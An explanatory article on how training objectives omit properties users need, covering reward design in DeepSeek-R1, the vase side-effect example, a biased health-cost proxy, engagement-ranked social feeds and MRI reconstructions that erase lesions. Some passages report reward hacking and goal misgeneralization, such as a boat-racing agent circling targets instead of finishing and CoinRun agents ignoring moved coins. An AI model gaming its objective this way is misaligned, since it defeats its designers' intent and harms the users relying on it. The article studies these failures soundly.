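# How training objectives omit properties that matter, and the side effects that follow

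## What a training objective leaves out

A *training objective* is the quantity a machine-learning procedure raises or lowers as it adjusts a system. It might be the share of photographs the system labels correctly, the points it earns in a game, or how often people prefer its answers to a rival system's. An objective almost never covers everything users need, and a property it omits can get worse during training while the score improves. Researchers have documented this in medical imaging, generated code, chat assistants and robots.

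### Losses, rewards and policies

Most current systems are neural networks, functions that turn an input into an output using a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes training in a way that fits its main varieties. Each setting of the parameters gives a different function, a scoring function measures how well each one does on the training data, and training looks for a setting that scores well.

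In *supervised learning*, the data are examples that come with an answer, such as X-rays with a radiologist's diagnosis. The objective is a *loss*, a number that grows as the system's output departs from the recorded answer, and training lowers its average over the examples. In *reinforcement learning*, the system acts in a setting such as a game, a building or a conversation, with no recorded answer to copy. The designers' formula turns the result into a number, the *reward*, which training raises. The system's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation, and is usually a neural network.

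*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training a language model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on mathematics, coding and logic problems with a simple reward. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct final answer and one for placing the reasoning and the answer between prescribed tags. The model produced 16 answers to each question. The training procedure scored each answer, subtracted the group's average score, and divided the difference by the group's standard deviation. It then adjusted the model's parameters to make answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. A small penalty limited how far the model could drift from a recent version of itself.

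Nothing else about an answer affected its score. If two of the 16 answers were correct and properly tagged, they got the same score even if one was clear and the other was confusing. Clarity was an *omitted property*, meaning something that users need from a system but that its training objective does not measure.

### The vase

The usual illustration comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. The paper argues that if the reward depends only on moving the box, the robot will probably knock over the vase.

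Suppose, for example, that the robot earns 1 for delivering the box and loses 0.01 for every step. The straight path, which breaks the vase, takes ten steps and scores 0.90, while the detour round the vase takes twelve and scores 0.88, so training settles on the straight path. Leaving the vase out of the reward has the same effect as giving it a value of zero, so training favours breaking the vase to save even one step. Amodei and colleagues made this point when they wrote that an objective focused on one aspect of the environment may implicitly express indifference to the others.

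A broken vase is a *side effect*, a change in the system's behaviour or surroundings that the objective neither asks for nor penalises. The designer can add a penalty for breaking it, but the robot could also short out electrical sockets or damage walls, and nobody can be confident of having listed every such hazard. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes the same difficulty in terms of implicit constraints. A person who wants a box moved across the room also wants the furniture unscratched and bystanders unhurt, but doesn't think to say so. To avoid having to list every hazard, Amodei and colleagues suggested a general penalty on changing the environment, which researchers have since developed as impact penalties.

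The vase was a thought experiment, but *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) cites a real case in which a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing them around the house.

### Two neighbouring faults

An objective can also include the property that matters but measure it badly. A well-known case comes from American health care, where hospitals and insurers use commercial software to select patients with complex needs for programmes that provide extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, these tools score roughly 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained one such tool's inputs, outputs and objective, along with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

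The designers wanted to predict need for care, but they trained the tool to predict a patient's total medical cost in the following year, which served as a *proxy*, or measurable stand-in, for need. The tool predicted cost well. At the median risk score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less because they received less care. An accurate forecast of cost therefore understated how ill they were. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fair cut-off by replacing healthier White patients above the line with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. In the simulation, the Black share of automatic enrolments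 rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

When the researchers and the manufacturer changed the training label from future cost to an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at equal risk scores fell by 84% in the manufacturer's national data.

The boundary between a bad measure and a missing one is not sharp, and the cost label could fairly be described as omitting unmet need. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) instead distinguishes three kinds of error. A reward may give the right considerations the wrong weights, capture a concept through the wrong quantities (as in the health-cost case), or measure the right quantity over too small a domain. The paper's example of the third is a city that monitors traffic speed only on its highways, which leaves out local streets and so pushes congestion onto their residents.

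Sometimes the objective is correct and the system still learns something else. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 for getting the coin and 0 for everything else, which was what the designers wanted. But in every training level, the coin was at the far right. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. Going right and getting the coin had earned identical rewards throughout training, so the reward did not favor learning one over the other.

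Success rates alone can hide this problem. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. Much of the collecting was incidental. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour, with no change to the reward.

This section is about omitted properties, but real cases rarely involve only one kind of failure. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a badly specified goal can also generalise badly. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which explains why the company's models had begun to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins, describes a case with several failures. A reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, one of several that users could select, gave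 higher scores to answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets that the company audited, so it was a bad measure of playfulness. There is no sign that the objective took account of repetition across millions of conversations, which is an omission. The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy setting, although the reward applied only within it. The side effect was harmless but hard to notice, since no evaluation score fell.

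### How hard training pushes

A flawed objective may do little damage if training barely optimises it. *Optimisation pressure* is how far training or search pushes the objective beyond its starting value. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, high proxy reward goes with real quality early in training. Later, the model reaches kinds of output for which the proxy is unreliable, and superficial features come to dominate the score.

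*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) offers a convenient formula. Write the reward as

$$r = \alpha q + (1-\alpha)s$$

where $q$ is the true acceptability of an output, $s$ is some spurious feature that the reward also picks up, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how well the reward is aligned. Take $\alpha = 0.7$, which sounds fairly good, and consider a change to the output that raises $s$ by 1 and lowers $q$ by 0.2. The reward changes by $0.3 - 0.14 = +0.16$, so training favours a change that makes the output worse. Early on there may be plenty of changes that raise $q$ and $s$ together. The trouble starts when those run out.

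An omitted property is at risk whenever it competes with the score for time, effort or space. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that under certain conditions, optimising any incomplete objective far enough leaves the user arbitrarily badly off. However, some errors in a reward can help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows mathematically that giving mediocre outputs a lower reward than they deserve can speed up real improvement, because it steers the policy away from settling on them. Since an incomplete objective does not always cause harm, researchers have to measure the omitted property to find out whether it has suffered.

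### Why objectives stay incomplete

Some properties are impractical to measure at every step of training. Amodei and colleagues gave the example of a cleaning robot that should throw away sweet wrappers but set aside stray phones. Asking people whether they have lost anything would settle most doubtful cases, but the robot cannot ask about every object on the floor.

Designers fail to anticipate other properties. When OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, nobody expected it to circle a cluster of targets, collecting points, and never finish the race. Omissions also occur in much simpler tasks, such as listing the valid answers to a question. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) had a language model write answer keys for 2,400 items, each with a reference set of valid answers, and 2,157 of the keys left out at least one. If such a key is used as a reward, a correct answer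 that its writer forgot earns nothing. The figure comes from one mid-sized model that wrote each key in a single attempt. A careful human examiner might do much better, but people also forget valid answers.

Some properties have no agreed measure. Obermeyer and colleagues make this point about health, which has many dimensions and no single precise measure. Cost was used instead, partly because insurers already had it in their records.

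Economists know this problem from the study of contracts. A complete contract would specify what each party owes in every possible circumstance, and almost no contract is complete. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, use the example of an order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday at a price of $200. The parties surely do not intend delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment if the peas arrive rotten, but the order does not state these exceptions. Contracts have gaps because the drafters did not think of a contingency, because drafting takes effort, or because no court could verify the term. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield match each of these to a cause of faulty rewards: designers fail to foresee a side effect, engineering is expensive, or nobody knows how to make a system learn from the reward they want. Parties also leave some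 gaps deliberately, as when they expect to renegotiate once they know more, and reward designers likewise plan to revise. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, where a complete contract would need a correct reward for every possible pair of prompt and response.

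Comparing a reward function to a contract is most useful for showing how they differ. A seller of peas has interests of his own, whereas an AI system has, at least in principle, only the goal its designer sets. But the seller knows without being told that rotten peas are unacceptable, and if he pretends otherwise, a court can use law and custom to read the missing term into the agreement. Nothing comparable supplies the missing terms of a reward function, so whatever its designer left out stays out until somebody notices and adds it.

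### Three questions for each case

For every case, it helps to ask what the objective scored, what the system lost and how, and what happened when someone added the missing property.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained with a reward for correct answers and formatting tags. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to follow and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek-AI attributes the mixing to the underlying model's training on several languages, and nothing in the reward favoured keeping to one. For the successor, DeepSeek-R1, the company added a third part to the reward, the proportion of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language. It also supplied thousands of examples of readable reasoning beforehand, so the clearer text is not due to the new term alone. When the company tested the term in isolation, performance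 on the tasks fell slightly. It accepted the loss because people prefer reasoning they can read.

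## Content recommendation: what happens to values the ranking score ignores

Most large social media platforms choose which posts to show by predicting *engagement*, meaning what each user will click, like, reply to or linger over. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Twitter (now X), which in April 2023 ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including retweets, replies and staying on a post for at least two minutes. Many platforms also survey users about which posts they value, but answers are scarce and engagement still dominates the ranking.

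The ranking score largely omits a feed's effects on its readers' mood and their opinion of their neighbours. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell used recommendation as the worked example for their theorem on incomplete objectives.

### A model of an incomplete score

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model describes the state of the world as a list of numbers. Each number measures an *attribute*, something people value, and people's overall satisfaction, or *utility*, rises with every attribute. The attributes draw on a limited resource, such as users' attention, so past some point the system can raise one only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The designer gives the system a proxy for utility that depends on only some of the attributes, and the system changes the world step by step, within the resource limit, until the proxy is as high as possible.

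According to Theorem 1, if this process settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits will be at its floor. Suppose the system has settled while an omitted attribute is still above its floor. Lowering that attribute slightly frees some of the resource, which the system can use to raise an attribute the proxy includes. The new state is possible and scores higher, which contradicts the assumption that the system had settled.

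A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper in 2020, welcomed it as a formal version of a remark by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell had warned that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it can affect "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values".

The recommender example has four attributes: advertising revenue (A), the quality of users' engagement (B), the diversity of the content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). Utility is their sum, and the limit on attention and screen space is

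$$A^2 + B^2 + C^2 + D^2 \le 100.$$

Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers settle on A + B as their proxy. Suppose that every floor is zero and that the feed starts in chronological order, with little revenue but plenty of diversity and well-being. One route the system could take is this:

| A | B | C | D | Proxy (A + B) | Utility |
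|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 18 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 6 | 3.74 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Utility rises before it falls. The limit applies to the squares of the attributes, so raising an attribute takes more of the resource the higher it already is. Moving A from 1 to 2 uses 3 units, while moving D from 7 to 6 frees 13, so the first trades benefit everyone. But between the final two rows, the proxy gains only 0.14 while the community loses all its remaining diversity and well-being. A team that watched only the proxy would see improvement at every step.

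The total loss is only about a fifth of the starting utility because nothing can fall below zero. Theorem 2 gives the condition for an unlimited loss. For every level of utility, the set of states that the resource allows and that reach at least that level must be *compact*, which here means that no attribute can grow or shrink without limit within the set. Loosely, pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad.

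If the condition holds for every level of utility, then fully optimising any incomplete proxy that rises with its attributes will take utility below any chosen level, provided that the floor of an unmentioned attribute is low enough. Compactness guarantees that, among the states with utility at or above the chosen level, there is one with the highest proxy value. From that state, the system can lower the unmentioned attribute and use the freed resources to raise the proxy further. The proxy's overall maximum therefore lies where utility is below the chosen level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse. If the condition fails, one can construct an incomplete proxy, and a route to its maximum, along which utility keeps returning to some fixed level.

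A smaller example shows what the condition rules out. Suppose utility is revenue plus well-being, and the two share 10 units of resource, with each unit producing one unit of either. Revenue can then rise without limit while well-being falls, and utility stays at 10. The set of acceptable states is unbounded, so it is not compact. Now suppose revenue of $A$ uses $2^A$ units instead. At a revenue of 1, well-being is 8 and utility is 9. At 5, well-being is −22 and utility is −17, and at 7 utility is −111. This version satisfies the condition and is arguably more realistic, since the last bit of attention is usually the hardest to win.

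### How much the assumptions carry

Much of the result depends on the assumption that the attributes compete for one resource. A NeurIPS reviewer complained that this kind of assumption was "doing a lot of work" and that the setting was too restricted to apply directly to any real reinforcement-learning problem. Posts in a feed do compete for places, but a varied feed might also keep people reading, in which case raising engagement would raise diversity too. Some of the resource may also be unused at the start. If the squares in the example summed to 60 instead of 100, the system could increase revenue for some time without reducing well-being.

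The theorems also describe the point where optimisation is complete, and no platform has found the feed with the highest possible engagement. In the table, a platform that stopped at a proxy of 10 would have left its users better off. Where a particular feed lies on this path has to be measured, because it can't be worked out from the theorems.

Finally, the proxy never changes, whereas real platforms revise theirs. A reviewer who rejected the whole set-up argued that engineers build systems for limited tasks and test each objective until the results are acceptable. The reviewer also doubted that a fixed list of numbers, reduced to a single value, could represent human preferences at all.

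### Two remedies and their price

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first remedy is to make the system leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged. If the proxy gives its attributes the same value that people do, any increase in the proxy then raises utility by the same amount. In the recommender example, holding C at 5 and D at 7 leaves 26 units of the resource for A and B, and utility is highest when A and B are each about 3.6. Utility rises from 18 to 19.2, which is below the possible 20, but there is no risk that it will fall.

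The system would have to hold steady many attributes that nobody has listed, which is difficult. Work on impact penalties tries to get around this problem. The reviewer who quoted Russell thought that holding these attributes steady might be undesirable even if it were easy. For example, if a tree is growing nearby and the proxy does not mention its height, the system has to keep cutting the tree back. A feed under the same rule would have to cancel any improvement in well-being that its users brought about themselves.

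The second remedy lets the designer replace the proxy at regular intervals or switch the system off. This guarantees nothing by itself, because in the worst case the system gives up a great deal of diversity for very little extra revenue, and the designer does best to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore require that the system lower an attribute the proxy omits only to raise one it includes. The system must also act slowly enough for the designer to react, and must not obstruct the designer's changes. At each interval, the proxy must include the attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of resource.

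In the example, those yields are 0.5 for revenue, 0.1 each for quality and diversity, and 0.07 for well-being. The designer should start by rewarding only revenue, since it is the scarcest, and switch when it is no longer the scarcest.

Combining the remedies works better still. At each interval, the proxy includes only the attributes with the highest and lowest yields, and the system holds the rest fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this converges on the best possible state. From the starting point in the table, it takes one round. Revenue and well-being share 50 units, and the best split sets each to 5, which raises utility to 20.

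The reviewer objected that calculating these yields requires the true utility function and resource constraint, and that a designer who had the utility function could simply use it as the objective. This objection is a little too strong, because the procedure needs only a ranking of attributes at the current state, and surveys might supply a rough ranking of the attributes that somebody thought to ask about.

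### An audit of Twitter's feed

Milli and colleagues measured what an engagement ranking does to some of these attributes. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each of them, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. The chronological list stands in for the model's starting state, since it reflects whom users chose to follow without any ranking. Participants then rated all the tweets in shuffled order.

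The ranked tweets were angrier than the chronological ones by 0.47 standard deviations, and by 0.75 among political tweets. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 each. After reading them, people felt worse about their political opponents (−0.17) and slightly better about their own side (+0.08). They reported more anger, sadness and anxiety, but also more happiness (+0.12), so not everything other than engagement got worse.

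Milli and colleagues also asked participants whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Participants rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall than the ones they would have seen without the algorithm, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated the ranked political tweets lower, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had already found that the ranked feed keeps people on the platform for longer. This pattern looks more like the middle rows of the table, where some attributes are already falling as others rise, than the collapse in Theorem 2.

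The researchers then added the missing property to the score. From the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated, they built a new list of the ten that person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement ranking. However, nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on opponents were about as common as before. What people say they want is an incomplete objective too, and here it left out exposure to political opponents. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets largely avoided the problem. The test may understate what a platform with millions of posts could do, because it had only about twenty tweets to choose from for each person, and about half of those had been selected for engagement.

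### Why engagement departs from what users value

People may engage with posts because they object to them. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, tested this idea with 715 American users of X in autumn 2024. The researchers ranked 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and security, by their importance to each participant. They compared this ranking with the values expressed in the posts, using a correlation that runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse.

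The values expressed in posts from accounts people followed matched their own fairly well, with a correlation of 0.30. The values the algorithm promoted from among those posts had a correlation of −0.15 with the reader's own, so on average it favoured posts expressing values the reader cared about less. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

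Epstein and colleagues suspect that the weight given to replies leads the feed to show people posts that conflict with their values. The posts that people liked and reposted agreed with their values, but the posts they replied to agreed much less, and for Democrats not at all. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, yet X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A user who argues with a post may therefore receive more posts like it, and argue with those too. The fault would then lie in the proxy's weights as much as in what it omits, and it would be fairly easy to correct. The explanation is still a conjecture, because the engagement data came from only 149 people and nobody has tested the mechanism experimentally.

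### Experiments that change the ranking

An audit can't establish how changing the ranking affects people. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science* in November 2025, describes an experiment with 1,256 users of X in the summer of 2024, before the American presidential election. The participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feeds and used a language model to check each political post for eight kinds of content, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. A post that showed at least four of them counted as hostile. After three days of normal use, the extension moved hostile posts down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others for a week, while control groups kept their usual feeds.

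Moving the hostile posts down cut exposure to them by 91%. Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Compared with the control group, those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer by the end, and those who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder. The researchers equate each change with about three years of the long-run trend in American partisan feeling. The effect is still small, and the 95% confidence interval for the warming, 0.15 to 4.06, only just excludes zero. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts also felt less angry and sad while scrolling, but this had faded by the final survey.

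This experiment also offers evidence on whether engagement and good feeling compete. Piccardi and colleagues found no statistically significant change in time spent, likes or reposts when people saw fewer hostile posts, and concluded that any effect would probably be small. However, those people liked 4.15% of posts, against 4.96% in the control group, and reposted 0.46%, against 0.74%. Both differences could be chance, but they are large enough that few companies would ignore them if they were real.

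An experiment on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds, suggests that a ranking can reduce toxic content without reducing users' enjoyment. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) summarises the study, which William Brady led and *Nature* published. For eight weeks around the 2024 election, 2,000 users received one of three feeds: an engagement ranking, a chronological feed, or a ranking that demoted very frequent posters and toxic posts and promoted constructive ones. Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement ranking increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. The third feed contained less outrage and toxicity than the engagement ranking, and after the election its users enjoyed Bluesky more.

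However, the engagement ranking filled the feed with outrage without significantly changing how much people posted, liked or shared, which it was supposed to increase. If that holds elsewhere, designers could undo some of the damage without giving up engagement. It may not, because Bluesky's users lean left and the study lasted only eight weeks.

### Where the results disagree

Researchers still don't know whether feed algorithms make people dislike their political opponents in any lasting way. In the largest earlier test, academics working with Meta switched Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds during the 2020 election. Engagement fell, but polarisation and political attitudes did not change. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned 4,965 X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. They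 also found no effect on feelings towards the opposing party, and none on well-being.

These results may differ from the others because the experiments measured and changed different things. Milli and colleagues asked people how they felt after each tweet, which may be a poor guide to how they feel a month later. Piccardi and colleagues moved only hostile posts, about a tenth of the average feed, whereas switching the algorithm off changes the whole feed at once, and some of those changes may cancel out. All the experiments also miss any effect that the ranking has on what people write, because they alter the feeds of a small share of a platform's users while everyone else goes on writing for the usual ranking.

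Gauthier and colleagues did find that X's algorithmic feed affected political opinions. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events towards conservative positions by 0.12. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people already using it, probably because it had led them to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following afterwards. This is a problem for the remedy of updating the proxy at intervals, which relies on the designer being able to react before much has changed. A new ranking score would not remove those accounts from users' lists of followed accounts, so part of the old ranking's effect would remain.

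## MRI reconstruction: how a lesion can vanish while image scores stay high

A brain scan by magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) can take many minutes. Hospitals increasingly shorten it by taking fewer measurements and having a neural network fill in the rest. The network is trained to minimize the difference between its output and a complete scan of the same patient, averaged over the whole image. It can therefore erase a small stroke with almost no effect on its score, even though comparison with a complete scan looks like a safer objective than an engagement ranking.

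### Filling the gap in a faster scan

An MRI scanner measures how much of an image consists of broad, gradual changes in brightness and how much of fine, rapid ones, in each direction, rather than recording the image point by point. A standard calculation called the inverse Fourier transform recovers the image from a complete set of these measurements. The scanner collects the measurements in lines, and its hardware fixes the rate, so the main way to save time is to collect fewer lines (Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues, *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction*, 2020). A fourfold acceleration collects about a quarter of the lines.

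Shorter scans have benefits. In *From Neural Networks to Neuroimaging*, DiCamillo, Lyo and colleagues cite an estimate that patients move during 10% to 42% of adult scan sequences, which spoils the images. They also mention a brain implant whose maker allows only 30 minutes of scanning in any 90-minute period.

When lines are missing, many images fit the data. Engineers used to narrow the choice with extra receiver coils and general assumptions about what images look like. A network instead learns from past scans what to expect. Researchers take complete scans, delete most of the lines, and train the network to produce the complete image from the lines that remain. The complete image is the *reference image*, and the loss measures how much the network's output differs from it.

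### PSNR and SSIM

A *fidelity metric* is a score that compares a reconstructed image with its reference. The simplest starts from the mean squared error (MSE): subtract one image from the other, square the difference at every pixel, and take the average. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts this on a logarithmic scale,

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{M^2}{\text{MSE}},$$

where $M$ is the highest possible brightness and the unit is the decibel (dB). Halving the mean squared error adds about 3 dB.

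The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the two images patch by patch. For a patch $x$ of one image and the matching patch $y$ of the other, it is

$$\text{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is a patch's average brightness, $\sigma^2$ is its variance, $\sigma_{xy}$ is the covariance of the two patches, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that keep the denominator away from zero. Identical patches score 1. SSIM is more sensitive than PSNR to local patterns, but an image's score is still an average over all its patches.

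### What the scanner did not measure

If an image has only two pixels and a scanner measures only the sum of their brightnesses, a measurement of 10 could come from (5, 5), (9, 1) or (2, 8). Adding some amount to one pixel and subtracting it from the other changes the image but not the measurement. The *null space* is the set of all such changes, the image content that the scanner did not measure. If $A$ is the operation that turns an image $x$ into measurements $y = Ax$, the null space contains every change $n$ for which $An = 0$, so the images $x$ and $x + n$ produce the same data.

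Now suppose the two pixels were equal in nearly all the training scans. A network that receives the sum 10 will output something close to (5, 5). If the first pixel contains a small bright lesion, so that the patient's true image is (9, 1), the lesion will be missing from the reconstruction.

Researchers often test a reconstruction by putting it back through the measurement formula and comparing the result with the scanner's data. Here the result is 5 + 5 = 10, which matches the data exactly. Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, point out that this test cannot detect any change within the null space, including an erased lesion or an invented blood vessel. Faster scans have a larger null space, so the network has to fill in more of the image and the test can check less of it.

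A better network could not solve the two-pixel problem from the sum alone. If one patient's image is (5, 5) and another's is (9, 1), the network receives the same input, 10, for both. A network that gives one answer per input must be wrong for at least one of them, by at least half the difference between the two images.

The practical importance of this depends on what real anatomy the null space can contain. Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, using brain scans from fastMRI, a public collection of raw scan data. They altered the images in ways that an eightfold accelerated scan would barely register. They added blood vessels to one image, removed vessels from another, and added a cyst to a third, in the pineal gland deep in the brain. The altered images looked realistic. The researchers then simulated accelerated scans of the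 original and altered versions, and a standard network produced nearly the same image for both, without the alteration. If the patient had really had the cyst, the reconstruction would have omitted it.

Much of a larger mass did show up in the measurements, and the part they did not capture no longer looked like the original mass. A network whose output agrees with the data could not have invented that mass in a patient without one. The experiment simulated a single receiver coil. Modern hospital scanners use several, which narrows the range of images that fit the data. The experiment shows that anatomically meaningful details can be absent from the measurements, but not how often this happens.

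### How averaging dilutes the loss of a lesion

A lesion that the measurements do reveal can still get little protection from the training objective. Mai and colleagues calculate how far PSNR falls when a network gets one small region badly wrong. Let $f$ be the lesion's share of the brain's volume, and let $r$ be the mean squared error inside the lesion divided by the mean squared error in the rest of the brain, $\text{MSE}_{\text{bg}}$. The overall error is then

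$$\text{MSE} = f\,r\,\text{MSE}_{\text{bg}} + (1-f)\,\text{MSE}_{\text{bg}} = \text{MSE}_{\text{bg}}\,\bigl(1+f(r-1)\bigr).$$

If the network had reconstructed the lesion as well as everything else, $r$ would be 1 and the bracket would equal 1. The change in PSNR is therefore

$$|\Delta\text{PSNR}| = 10\log_{10}\bigl(1+f(r-1)\bigr).$$

Mai and colleagues apply this to an acute lacunar infarct, a small stroke deep in the brain. The infarct has a volume of 100 mm³, so it is about 5.8 mm across, large enough to appear on an ordinary clinical scan. It fills about 0.007% of a 1.4-litre brain. They set $r$ at 100. That would be right if, for example, the network's typical error were 2% of full brightness and the erased infarct had stood out from its surroundings by 20%, because an error ten times as large has a square a hundred times as large.

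Erasing the lesion in this example lowers PSNR from 33.98 dB to 33.95 dB. Mai and colleagues estimate a change of 0.027 to 0.036 dB for brains of 1.2 to 1.6 litres. Erasing a 5 mm³ microbleed would change PSNR by less than 0.002 dB, too little to show at the usual two decimal places. At the same error ratio, a lesion would need a volume of about 3,700 mm³, equal to a ball 19 mm across, for its erasure to lower PSNR by 1 dB.

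The dilution also affects training. With squared error as the loss, erasing the infarct raises the loss on that scan by 0.7%. If one training scan in twenty contains such an infarct, erasing all of them raises the average loss by only 0.035%. Rendering healthy tissue slightly better would lower the loss by more than that.

SSIM has the same weakness. Suppose a lesion touches 200 of the 100,000 patches in one brain slice, and erasing it lowers SSIM in those patches from 0.96 to 0.50. The score for the slice falls by about 0.0009, and the score for the whole brain falls by less, because most slices do not contain the lesion.

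Squared error also ignores the direction of a mistake. Darkening a lesion by 0.2 adds as much error as brightening healthy tissue by 0.2. SSIM has a related symmetry, since swapping $x$ and $y$ doesn't change the score. Erasing a patient's lesion therefore scores the same as adding that lesion to the image of an otherwise identical patient without one. But a missed stroke may go untreated, while a false one is more likely to lead to another scan. Some researchers have responded by training with losses that give lesions extra weight.

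All these figures are calculations that assume uniform error outside the lesion, and Mai and colleagues do not estimate how often networks erase infarcts. Erasures may be less common than the arithmetic alone would suggest, because a network does not learn about each lesion separately. Whatever it learns about rendering the edges of vessels and folds probably helps it render the edges of an infarct too. The formula shows only that PSNR would not reveal an erased infarct.

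### Accuracy against realism

Suppose many patients produce the same measurements, so the network receives the same input for all of them. Of the images that fit those measurements, 5% contain a lesion of brightness 1 at a certain spot, and the other 95% have brightness 0 there.

A network trained to minimise squared error should draw the same average image in every patient, a smear at 5% of the lesion's brightness that matches no real patient. The squared error is $0.95^2 = 0.9025$ in the 5% of patients who have the lesion and $0.05^2 = 0.0025$ in the rest, so the average is 0.0475. A network trained for realism would have to draw a full lesion in a random 5% of patients and nothing in the others. Its squared error is 1 when the drawing is wrong, which happens in $2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95 = 9.5\%$ of cases, so its average is 0.095.

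Among 1,000 such patients, 50 have the lesion and the realistic network draws 50 lesions. On average, only 2.5 of those drawings are for patients who have it. The network erases about 47 real lesions and invents about as many false ones, and every image looks plausible. In imaging, the term *hallucination* covers both errors: adding realistic details absent from the patient and replacing real details with typical ones.

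A network could also leave the spot blank in every reconstruction. The table compares all three outputs. The last column is based on a hypothetical judge who is shown either a real image or a reconstruction, with equal probability, and makes the best possible guess about which it is.

| Output | Average squared error | Judge's rate of success |
|---|---|---|
| Smear at 5% brightness in every patient | 0.0475 | 100% |
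| No lesion in any patient | 0.05 | 52.5% |
| Full lesion in a random 5% of patients | 0.095 | 50% |

Leaving the lesion out of every image is almost optimal for both error and realism. The error is only slightly above the minimum, and the judge does barely better than chance. Combining a fidelity score with a realism score would therefore do little to preserve a rare lesion that the measurements do not reveal. If the measurements strongly indicate a lesion, so that 90% of the matching images contain it, the reconstruction that minimizes squared error shows it at 90% brightness and the problem largely disappears.

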